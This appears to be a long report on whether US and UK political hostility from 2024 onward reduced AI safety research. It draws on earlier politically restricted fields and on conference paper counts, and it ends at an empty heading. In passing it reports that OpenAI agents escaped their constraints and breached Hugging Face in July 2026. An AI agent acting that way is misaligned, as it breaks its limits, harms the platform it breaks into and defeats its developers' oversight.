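# Do political headwinds reduce the output of AI safety research?

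## The political turn against AI safety and who does the research

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes structured tests of what a system can do, measures that stop people from misusing it, the assessment of dangerous capabilities such as computer hacking, and alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Companies, universities and government institutes do this work. From 2024 the field lost political support, above all in the United States, where officials rejected the word "safety", renamed the government's testing centre and attacked the field's advocates. Whether this also reduced the research is a separate question, since an institution can drop the word from its website and continue the same experiments.

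### The political sequence, 2023 to 2026

Governments took up AI safety in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces the British effort to a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The United States launched its own institute in November 2023. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that month, and the United States and China both joined the resulting Bletchley Declaration (Chatham House, *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek*, 2025). Japan, Canada and South Korea then announced institutes, and in autumn 2024 the US government announced an international network to link the institutes.

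Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI when he returned to office in January 2025. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Vance said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The full speech was less one-sided, since Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and said near the end that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

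The American and British governments both declined to sign the summit's statement. By June both had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

Kraus attributes part of the hostility to a belief, common in some Republican circles, that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, contained a section on removing "red tape" and recommended that the Commerce Department strike misinformation, diversity and climate change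 from its AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide for organisations. None of those topics concerns hacking, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems, and other parts of the plan did address some AI risks. The administration was officially attacking something narrower than the research field, though Kraus thought it might come to treat every discussion of AI risk with suspicion.

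He also doubts that Trump alone caused the shift. France had begun planning the Paris summit well before the American election, and in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect its own start-up Mistral. Industry lobbying and the growing commercial success of AI also contributed. These other causes make it harder to blame any later fall in research on Washington.

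In 2026 the administration partly reversed course, for security reasons. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower than the earlier version. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order may not be read as creating a licensing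 requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation (testing models before release). The order does not contain the word "safety", and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, summed up its aims as faster innovation and better security.

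AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, were then involved in a series of accidents. In July OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and further incidents followed, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). At the end of September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

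On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force coordinates federal policy and does not regulate companies. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted on American primacy.

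The name came from another executive order, dated 29 September, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Eastern Eye reported in *Trump’s AI power move*. For now, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The day after the order, NIST staff modified the topic page on artificial intelligence that the agency has kept since 2017. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists testing and evaluation among the agency's tasks.

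Public opinion had meanwhile turned against the industry. In one exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so many voters may have had electricity bills in mind. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which cites the poll in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, with some Republican support. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who favours strong rules, thinks a presidential veto would be hard to overcome (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

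### Who does the research and what they produce

The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do safety research on their own products. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask an agent to book a flight and then check whether it booked the right one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking the final booking is no longer enough, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result, so the tester has to read every step. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm or helping someone who intends harm. One example is a filter that recognises requests for instructions on growing a dangerous virus and blocks the answers. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model on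 its tests, risks and safeguards. It might include how often the model answered such requests before and after the developer added the filter.

Government institutes test AI models built by others. By late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were submitting their most powerful models to the British or American institute before release, according to *Vibe shifts*, an essay in Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication. The institutes give their findings to the developer, publish some of them, and write methods and guidance for others to use. An Associated Press report, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), contrasts American AI testing, which depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

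Universities produce papers, software and test methods that anyone can reuse. Academics publish most of what they finish, but they seldom see a model before its release.

A count of papers includes only published results, so it reflects research at universities better than research at government institutes. A university group that stops publishing has probably stopped working on the subject, but a government institute can run dozens of tests and publish none of them.

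### How politics can reach the work

A president can influence AI safety research most directly through orders and appointments. He can tell an agency what to test, whom to report to and what to keep secret, and he can replace its head. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. Some observers think closer White House control threatens the centre's independence, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money.

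A government can also reduce testing without forbidding it, though more slowly, by keeping budgets so low that a small staff can examine only a few models. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Changes in grant funding can draw researchers outside government towards a subject as well as drive them from it. In the June order Trump told his budget office to look for grant programmes with money available for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. A computer scientist who works on these vulnerabilities could therefore gain funding from the same administration that cut funding for a colleague who studies bias.

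Politics affects private companies through procurement and regulation. The federal government is a large customer, and it can investigate companies or change the rules for a whole industry. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer both sit on the Super Intelligence Force. Air Street Press observed that technology companies hurried to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return became more likely, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use.

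Self-censorship can happen without an official act. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, described a growing consensus among safety advocates in early 2025 that they should learn "to speak Republican" and present their proposals as AI security. After Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", which binds only federal agencies, Elon Musk agreed on social media to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Unlike a name change, a research proposal that a scientist never writes leaves no trace, so of the ways politics could reduce research, self-censorship is the hardest to measure and the easiest to exaggerate.

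The table ranks the institutions by how much power politicians have over their work. The ranking is based only on the available routes of influence, regardless of how far anyone used them.

| Exposure | Institution | Main output | Main routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | US testing centre (CAISI, later CAISSI) | Model tests, public assessments, guidance | Orders, appointments, budget |
| High | UK AISI | Model tests, research papers, software | The same routes, in the hands of British ministers |
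| Medium | US universities | Papers, methods, open tools | Federal grants, self-censorship |
| Lower | AI companies | Internal tests, safeguards, system cards, papers | Procurement, regulatory threats, self-censorship |

An institute can be exposed to political pressure without coming under it. British ministers have much the same power over UK AISI as the White House has over CAISI, but the open hostility came mainly from Washington, which can influence a British institute only through diplomacy. The two institutes are therefore useful to compare, as similar bodies under different governments. Ranking companies as the least exposed is debatable. They pay for their own research, but a firm that hopes for defence contracts has reasons to please an administration that a university department does not. Still, companies do not always follow the government's lead. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking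 policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

If politics reduced the research, the losses should be largest near the top of the table. An equal fall at a company and at the federal centre would suggest another cause, such as commercial competition.

### Two rival accounts

Much of the argument that the political turn severely weakened AI safety work concerns policy, meaning summits, laws and declarations. Sympathetic researchers can keep running tests even if the movement loses every legislative fight. But there is also evidence of damage to research, since by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its work. Chatham House had warned as early as February 2025 that Washington might wind down its institute and leave a vacuum in global leadership. Leicht argued that the setback was more than temporary because officials saw safety as a Democratic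 cause, which led to Republican retaliation, while Democrats did little to defend it.

On the other account, only the rhetoric changed. Air Street Press observed that the safety debate had cooled in 2024, the same year its annual State of AI Report carried its longest section yet on safety research. It argued that laboratories that once hired few safety researchers were now publishing "mountains" of such work. The essay predates Trump's inauguration, so it cannot show how research fared under a hostile government, and the length of a section in an investor's report is a rough measure of output. The essay also attributed the calmer mood to agents being too brittle for most sophisticated misuse, an explanation that is less convincing since the breach of Hugging Face.

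Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* gives a better reason to expect the work to survive. Whatever governments think of "safety", they want to understand what AI systems can do for the sake of national security and innovation, and institutes that test models help them do that. She also foresaw that a prominent incident could revive official concern, as the events of 2026 did. Leicht was sceptical of rebranding, arguing that politicians would recognise the old agenda under the new name and want to know what had changed. His objection applies most strongly to proposals for regulation and less to testing, because a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is useful to an intelligence chief whatever it is called.

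Both accounts are too coarse to settle the question, because research can disappear from view in four ways. Researchers may describe it in different terms or continue it without publishing, it may move to another institution (displacement), or it may end. CAISSI's silence alone is equally consistent with research that continues unpublished and research that has ended.

A rising number of papers does not prove that politics did no harm, either, because a growing field can lose a good deal of work and still grow. The relevant comparison is with the output there would have been without the political change. Publication lag also makes any effect harder to detect, since a paper that appears in 2025 often reports experiments planned in 2024, before Vance went to Paris. No study yet appears to have measured the effect directly.

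## What happened to earlier research fields under political attack

American politicians restricted or attacked research on gun injuries in 1996, on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, and on sexual behaviour and drug use in 2003, and researchers later tried to measure the effect on each field. Gun research fell behind the rest of science for about a decade, while American stem-cell research had largely recovered after six years. Many of the scientists whose grants came under attack in 2003 kept studying the same subject but described it in different words.

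### Gun injuries after the Dickey amendment

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded research on gun injuries. In 1996 Congress added a clause to the agency's budget barring it from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Jay Dickey, an Arkansas congressman, introduced the clause, known as the Dickey Amendment, with the backing of the National Rifle Association. Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had devoted to firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*.

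The amendment did not forbid research on guns, but *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* (Kellermann and Rivara, 2013) explains why it worked much like a ban. Nobody knew exactly what the clause allowed, and officials would not risk their jobs or the CDC's budget to find out. CDC grants to outside researchers soon dried up. Lawyers and sociologists call it a chilling effect when people give up permitted work because they fear the consequences. Kellermann had a stake in the issue, since his studies of guns in the home were among the best known in the field. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

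*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017) gives a widely cited estimate of how little research gun violence received relative to its death toll. It compares the death rates of 30 leading causes of death in the United States with the federal funding and medical papers devoted to each between 2004 and 2015. A regression, which fits a line through these points, predicted that a cause as deadly as gun violence would have $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 papers. Gun violence had $22 million (1.6% of the prediction) and 1,738 papers (4.5%). Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, killed about as many people, but gun violence had 0.7% of its funding and about 4% of its papers. No other cause on the list had so few papers for its death toll.

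Stark and Shah measured this gap only after the amendment, so their figures cannot show how much of it already existed in 1995. Research on falls received even less money per death than research on guns, although Congress had put no such clause on it. Injuries in general attract less research than diseases, but that explains only part of the gap, because road accidents and poisonings are also injuries and both had more research money and papers than guns.

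Separating the amendment's effect from older neglect requires figures from before 1996. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared papers on guns and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after the amendment. According to Stark and Shah's summary, they found that gun papers increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010.

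Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, assembled a longer series that measures gun papers as a share of all papers in the same disciplines. They searched a large journal database with 770 keyword combinations and screened the results by hand, then used a statistical method to find the years in which the trend changed direction. The share grew by about 18% a year from 1984 until 1996, the year of the amendment, when growth stopped. It fell by 8.4% a year from 2002 to 2011, a total loss of slightly more than half, and then rose by about 20% a year.

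The end of growth in 1996 fits the political explanation well. The later decline fits less well, because it began six years after the amendment, long after papers already under way in 1996 had appeared. A slow loss of people could explain the delay, if students chose other subjects and older researchers retired without successors. The decline could also have had another cause. The CDC's money had gone to medicine, but the share also fell in the social and behavioural sciences, by 9.8% a year from 2001 to 2011. In clinical journals it fell by an estimated 26% a year, but only from 2004 to 2008, and that decline was not statistically significant.

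John Lott, who heads the Crime Prevention Research Center, rejects the whole account. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019), he reported that the number of gun articles in medical journals was roughly flat between 1996 and 2012. Pages rose from 459 in 1996 to 753 in 2002, then fell back to 456 in 2012. He argued that research had merely failed to grow and that nobody had driven experts from the field. He also found that only 3.2% of the gun papers published between 1992 and 2013 acknowledged federal money, and that the share was slightly higher after 2000 than before.

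Lott's testimony was not peer reviewed, but his count agrees with other work. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) describes a study that the advocacy group supported as showing a 64% fall in articles after 1996. Chien and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that the number of articles stayed level until 2012 and declined only relative to the growth of the scientific literature. The campaigners and Lott therefore disagreed about whether a field has declined if its output stays level while that of neighbouring fields more than doubles.

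Lott's point about funding is harder to dismiss, since the loss of grants that supported so few papers cannot directly explain a large fall. He adds that most social scientists need no outside money because they analyse data that agencies such as the FBI or the CDC have already collected. But someone has to pay to collect that data. According to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, the long gap in funding left American data on gun injuries fragmented and useful only for narrow studies. A count of papers misses surveys that no agency commissioned and the papers that others might have written from them.

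Lott also objected that Stark and Shah's search of the medical literature left out economists and criminologists, but Chien and colleagues included the social sciences and found a long relative fall there too. Some of the research continued under another department. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* records that the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, kept supporting studies of firearm injury while the health agencies were blocked. The change of department also changed the questions studied, because criminal justice researchers concentrate on deterrence and investigation, whereas public health researchers look at social conditions and prevention.

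Gun violence research began to recover before federal money returned. After the Newtown school shooting in December 2012, President Obama instructed the health agencies to fund research on the causes of gun violence. Lott counts 121 articles in medical journals in 2013 and 196 in 2014. He notes that researchers must have started most of them before any new grants arrived, and that private donors paid for some. Large federal awards came much later, totaling more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022.

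### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body, were first isolated in 1998 by James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, so federal funding for the research was disputed from the start. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which federal grants could support research on existing stem-cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund this work. Scientists with federal grants needed a physically separate laboratory to study newer lines.

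The policy led to the first federal grants the field had ever had, an increase over the funding of 2000. Scientists nevertheless regarded it as a restriction because they had expected better terms under the previous administration's plans, and it was a cut compared with what laboratories had been planning for. The choice of counterfactual therefore matters here as well.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the effect of Bush's stem cell policy, using the most careful design among the studies of the three precedents. They started from 16 founding papers on these cells, listed in a report the NIH published two months before Bush's announcement. For every year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited the 16, separating those with a US-based corresponding author from the rest. Almost anyone who built on the early discoveries had to cite at least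 one of the 16, so the citations measure follow-up research.

American science was losing its lead in many fields at once, so simply comparing American and foreign papers would have been misleading. Furman and colleagues repeated the count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and excited biologists similarly, but no politician restricted it. They estimated the policy's effect as the change in the American position in stem cells minus the change in RNA interference.

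American follow-up research was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The average shortfall from 2004 to 2007 was 29%. In 2007, the last year of the data, the shortfall was about 21%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The top 25 universities had an average shortfall of about 33%, compared with 46% at all other American institutions, and they recovered more fully. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists with foreign co-authors also did better, and their joint papers fell significantly only in 2001.

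The study may overstate the loss. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field, partly in the hope of overtaking the United States. Foreign research may therefore have grown because of the American policy, which would make the American shortfall look larger than the number of projects Americans gave up. The result also depends on the comparison field. When adult and animal stem-cell research replaces RNA interference, the shortfall is 36% in 2002 and 2003 and disappears afterwards. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because a laboratory could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse cells. But such switching should have widened the gap, so the smaller figure may mean that American stem-cell research was falling behind more generally.

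Bush announced his policy in August 2001, but a project in this field took at least six months to reach print, so the decline in 2001 must have begun before the announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute it to the uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the NIH stopped reviewing grant applications it had already invited. They concede that they cannot separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the policy itself. The case is relevant to other political attacks because researchers seem to have held back before any rule was in force.

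Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on total American output, although they too saw an early lag. Of the 1,847 papers they identified on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, 34% had American authors. The American share was also 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem-cell research over about the same years.

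Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the period and measure used. Only 42 papers on the subject appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so an average over the whole decade gives those years almost no weight. Furman and colleagues tracked citations year by year, which makes the dip easy to see. Someone evaluating the field in 2003 would have found severe damage, but by 2010 they would have found very little.

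Vakili and colleagues also found that publications rose steeply in five states, including California and Massachusetts, that began funding the work in 2005 and 2006, while publications from states without such programmes declined. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors. American stem-cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. The lasting loss was in creating new cell lines, the activity Bush had singled out. This accounted for less than a tenth of the field's papers, so its decline hardly affected the total.

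### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked in 2003

In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania proposed to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, after a hearing on ten grants, a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. Most concerned sexual behaviour, drug use and other topics related to HIV. A Christian lobbying group, the Traditional Values Coalition, later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant and defended them all. Because the scientists lost no funding, unlike those whose grants the US government terminated in 2025, any change in their behaviour was a response to the attack alone.

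The sociologist Joanna Kempner asked the scientists what they had changed. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) reports her interviews with 30 of them and a 2006 survey completed by 82 of the 162 on the various lists. About half of the survey respondents (51%) said they now removed words that might attract attention from the titles and summaries of their NIH applications. The deleted words included "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange". One scientist wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

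About a quarter of the respondents (24%) changed more than their wording. Seven percent redesigned their studies to make them less politically sensitive, including one who switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying the sexual health of married heterosexual couples. Seventeen percent dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four of the 82 respondents changed their careers because of the controversy: two took jobs with a guaranteed salary, one left the country and one left academic research.

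Rewording was thus three times as common as abandoning a study. Most of those who reworded called the change cosmetic. NIH officials often recommended the new wording, but one scientist said that following their advice honestly could mean "doing a different project". About 10% of the scientists felt proud to be on the list, and some called it a reason to finish the research, although even these scientists censored themselves to some extent.

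Kempner did not survey a comparison group, so she could not tell whether some of the dropped studies would have ended anyway. The scientists were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. About half of those she approached did not answer, and at least three refused because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while others were eager to tell their story. She says the study cannot prove cause. It also covers only people who already held NIH grants, so it would miss a doctoral student who heard about the list and chose another subject.

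The rewording also made the loss harder to measure. Kempner could not count grants on sexuality with a keyword search of the NIH database, because the scientists had removed the keywords. In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, researchers in Sweden said that fear of a backlash had also delayed their publications.

### Telling the four outcomes apart

Much of the research on sex workers continued under other names, so searching the NIH database for "sex workers" in 2006 would have wrongly suggested that it had stopped. Counting all stem-cell papers would have hidden the decline in new cell lines. Avoiding both mistakes in the AI cases requires five separate records: inputs (money, staff and access to models), tests run, results published, topics (the questions under study, whatever they are called), and destination (where people, money and findings went).

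The table shows what each of the four outcomes predicts, provided nothing else changes.

| Record | Relabelled | Hidden | Displaced | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Steady | Steady | Fall at the old institution, rise at a new one | Fall, or go to other subjects |
| Tests run | Steady | Steady | Fall at the old institution, rise at a new one | Fall |
| Results published | Steady, in new words | Fall | Fall at the old institution, later rise at a new one | Fall after a delay |
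| Topics | Same questions under new names | Same questions, visible only inside | Same or similar questions elsewhere | Questions disappear |
| Destination | Unchanged | Findings go to a closed circle of readers | Staff or money reappear elsewhere | No successor |

Hidden and abandoned research both leave a gap in the published record, and only the number of tests can distinguish them. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and publishes ten reports one year, then publishes none the next. If it tested 20 models again, it hid its work, but if it tested only two, it stopped most of it. Outsiders who don't know how many tests it ran have to rely on indirect signs, such as budgets, job advertisements and remarks by the companies whose models the institute examines.

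Real cases combine these outcomes. American stem-cell research first shrank, then partly moved to other funders and states. Most of the scientists in Kempner's study relabelled their work, a minority stopped some of it, and one took the research abroad. Moving research elsewhere may also change it, as it did when a crime agency was left to study gun injuries. An AI safety test that moves from a public institute to a company may lose its independence even if its method stays the same.

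### Measuring loss in a growing field

Even complete records do not reveal what a growing field would have produced without the political change. The usual way to estimate this is to compare the exposed field with one that politicians left alone:

effect = (exposed after ÷ exposed before) ÷ (comparison after ÷ comparison before)

A result of 1 means that the two fields grew at the same rate, and a result below 1 means that the exposed field grew more slowly. In an invented example, the exposed field rises from 100 to 150 papers a year while the comparison field rises from 100 to 200. The exposed field grows by a factor of 1.5 and the comparison field by a factor of 2, so the result is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. The exposed field publishes 50% more papers than before, but 25% fewer than the 200 it would have published had it grown at the comparison field's rate.

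The same arithmetic resolves much of the dispute over gun research. Lott's figures show no change in the number of gun articles while medical articles as a whole rose by 133%, so gun articles fell by 57% relative to medical articles. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, the campaign whose claim he set out to refute, had reported a 60% fall between 1996 and 2010. The two figures are nearly the same, and Lott and the campaign mainly disagreed about whether gun research should be compared with the rest of medicine.

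The ratio measures the effect of politics only if both fields would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which one could reasonably dispute. Gun research had been growing much faster than other research until 1996. The 0.43 figure understates the loss if some of that faster growth would have continued, and overstates it if the boom was about to end anyway. Figures for several years before the political change help to judge which is more likely, which is why Furman and colleagues checked whether the American position in stem cell research had already been weakening before 2001.

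The comparison can also mislead if work moves from one field to the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both fields would have grown from 100 papers to 200, but 25 papers move from the exposed field to the comparison field. The exposed field then grows to 175 papers and the comparison field to 225. The ratio of their growth is 1.75 divided by 2.25, or about 0.78, which suggests a loss of 22%. The exposed field has actually lost 12.5%, and total output has not changed. Something similar probably happened with stem cells when other countries expanded their programmes. A study of AI safety that used British output for comparison would have the same error if American researchers moved to British institutions.

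Relabelling also produces a false loss. If a search for the word "safety" identifies the exposed papers, and 30 of the 150 papers in the first example no longer contain it, the search finds only 120 and the ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.6. Furman and colleagues avoided this problem with their citation method, since a scientist who changes a paper's title usually still cites the work it builds on. They note that even this method would fail if scientists stopped citing controversial papers to avoid funders' attention. For AI safety, a list of named researchers or a reading of the abstracts could serve the same purpose, but would take more work.

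### Where the precedents fit AI safety badly

Gun researchers and Kempner's scientists depended heavily on federal agencies, but AI companies and philanthropists probably fund most AI safety work, so the stem-cell case is the better guide. In the years after Bush's decision, private funding roughly matched public funding, as far as Furman and colleagues could tell, and the universities that found donors easily suffered least. On that evidence, hostility from Washington should do less harm to AI safety than the Dickey amendment did to gun research. But Harvard and other elite institutions took several years to raise the money and build separate laboratories, and poorer universities had not fully caught up by the end of the study period.

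AI companies also differ from the philanthropists who pay for stem-cell research, because they want a product to sell rather than the research itself. They have their own reasons to test and restrict their models. Customers avoid unreliable software, and a system that breaks into other firms' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, is a legal and commercial danger to its maker. These motives do not depend on whether officials approve of the word "safety", but they can weaken without political pressure, for instance when a rival is about to release a better model. A company that cuts its safety team under a hostile government may therefore have done so for unrelated reasons, and the three precedents are little help in identifying the motive.

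Political pressure on AI safety has also been less uniform than the pressure on gun research. Congress discouraged nearly all CDC research on guns, whereas the Trump administration opposed work on AI bias and misinformation but then, in June 2026, asked for tests of models' ability to hack. Safety research therefore needs to be counted by topic, because the total could stay level while one topic collapsed and another boomed, much as the total for stem cell research hid what happened to new cell lines.

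The loss of political support is also harder to date for AI safety than for stem-cell research. The stem-cell study depends on a surprise announcement on a known day, but support for AI safety declined from 2024 onwards through an election, speeches, name changes and dismissals, some of which people in the field saw coming. If researchers adjusted early, as stem-cell scientists apparently did after the 2000 election, a comparison that starts with Vance's speech in February 2025 would use a baseline that politics had already lowered, and would underestimate the effect.

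It is also hard to find an equivalent of RNA interference, a field of the same age and promise that politicians ignored. Research on making AI models more capable is an obvious candidate because it draws on the same people, conferences and computers. But commercial demand has greatly enlarged that research for reasons unrelated to attitudes to safety, so a ratio below 1 might mean only that investors had put their money into capabilities.

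## Safety papers at the main AI conferences, 2019 to 2026

The share of papers on safety at the leading AI conferences has risen every year since 2021, including after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. But more than half of the 2025 papers had been submitted by the end of that month, so politics could not have had much effect before 2026. The figures for 2026 are incomplete. The counts also include very little research on dangerous capabilities, the subject closest to the work of the government institutes.

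Computer scientists publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, as medical researchers do in journals. Researchers submit finished papers several months before the conference, and the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

### How language models counted the papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

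A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It classified unclear cases as safety or ethics, which left 3,172 candidates for safety. A model with longer instructions then assessed how central safety was to each candidate, discarding those that mentioned it only in passing and keeping 2,182. A keyword search could not have made these distinctions, since "alignment" can mean giving a model the right aims or matching up two images.

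Silva defines safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A study of why an image classifier misclassifies blurred photographs belongs under reliability instead. Silva took the definition from the safety policies of the leading AI companies because the companies use those policies to decide which risks to act on.

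The paper criticizes the field, arguing that AI safety has displaced AI ethics while ignoring harm to Black people. It reports that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. As Silva acknowledges, that number is low partly because the definition puts most work on social bias in the ethics class. The definition cannot explain the growth, however, because it was the same in every year.

To check the labels, Silva had a language model from another developer repeat both rounds on samples of several hundred papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but most papers pass that test, so two careless readers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa for centrality, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One author then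 read the papers on which the models disagreed about centrality and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. This check relied on one person's judgement and could not catch papers that both models had misread. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the trend is more reliable because the looser count from the first round rises in much the same way.

A second dataset covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but it begins in 2019 and runs into 2026. Its compilers used a language model to classify all 55,794 accepted papers by their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety research. The figures for 2026 include ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year.

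*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), instead uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. This field is broader than AI safety and includes fairness, privacy and transparency. One of the chapter's categories is "security and safety".

| Year | Accepted papers, three conferences | Safety papers, three conferences | Safety share, three conferences | Safety papers, ten conferences (Silva) | Security and safety papers, six conferences (Stanford HAI) |
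|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | 162 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 168 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | – | 215 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | – | 285 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 276 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 521 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 641 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

### Why the totals differ

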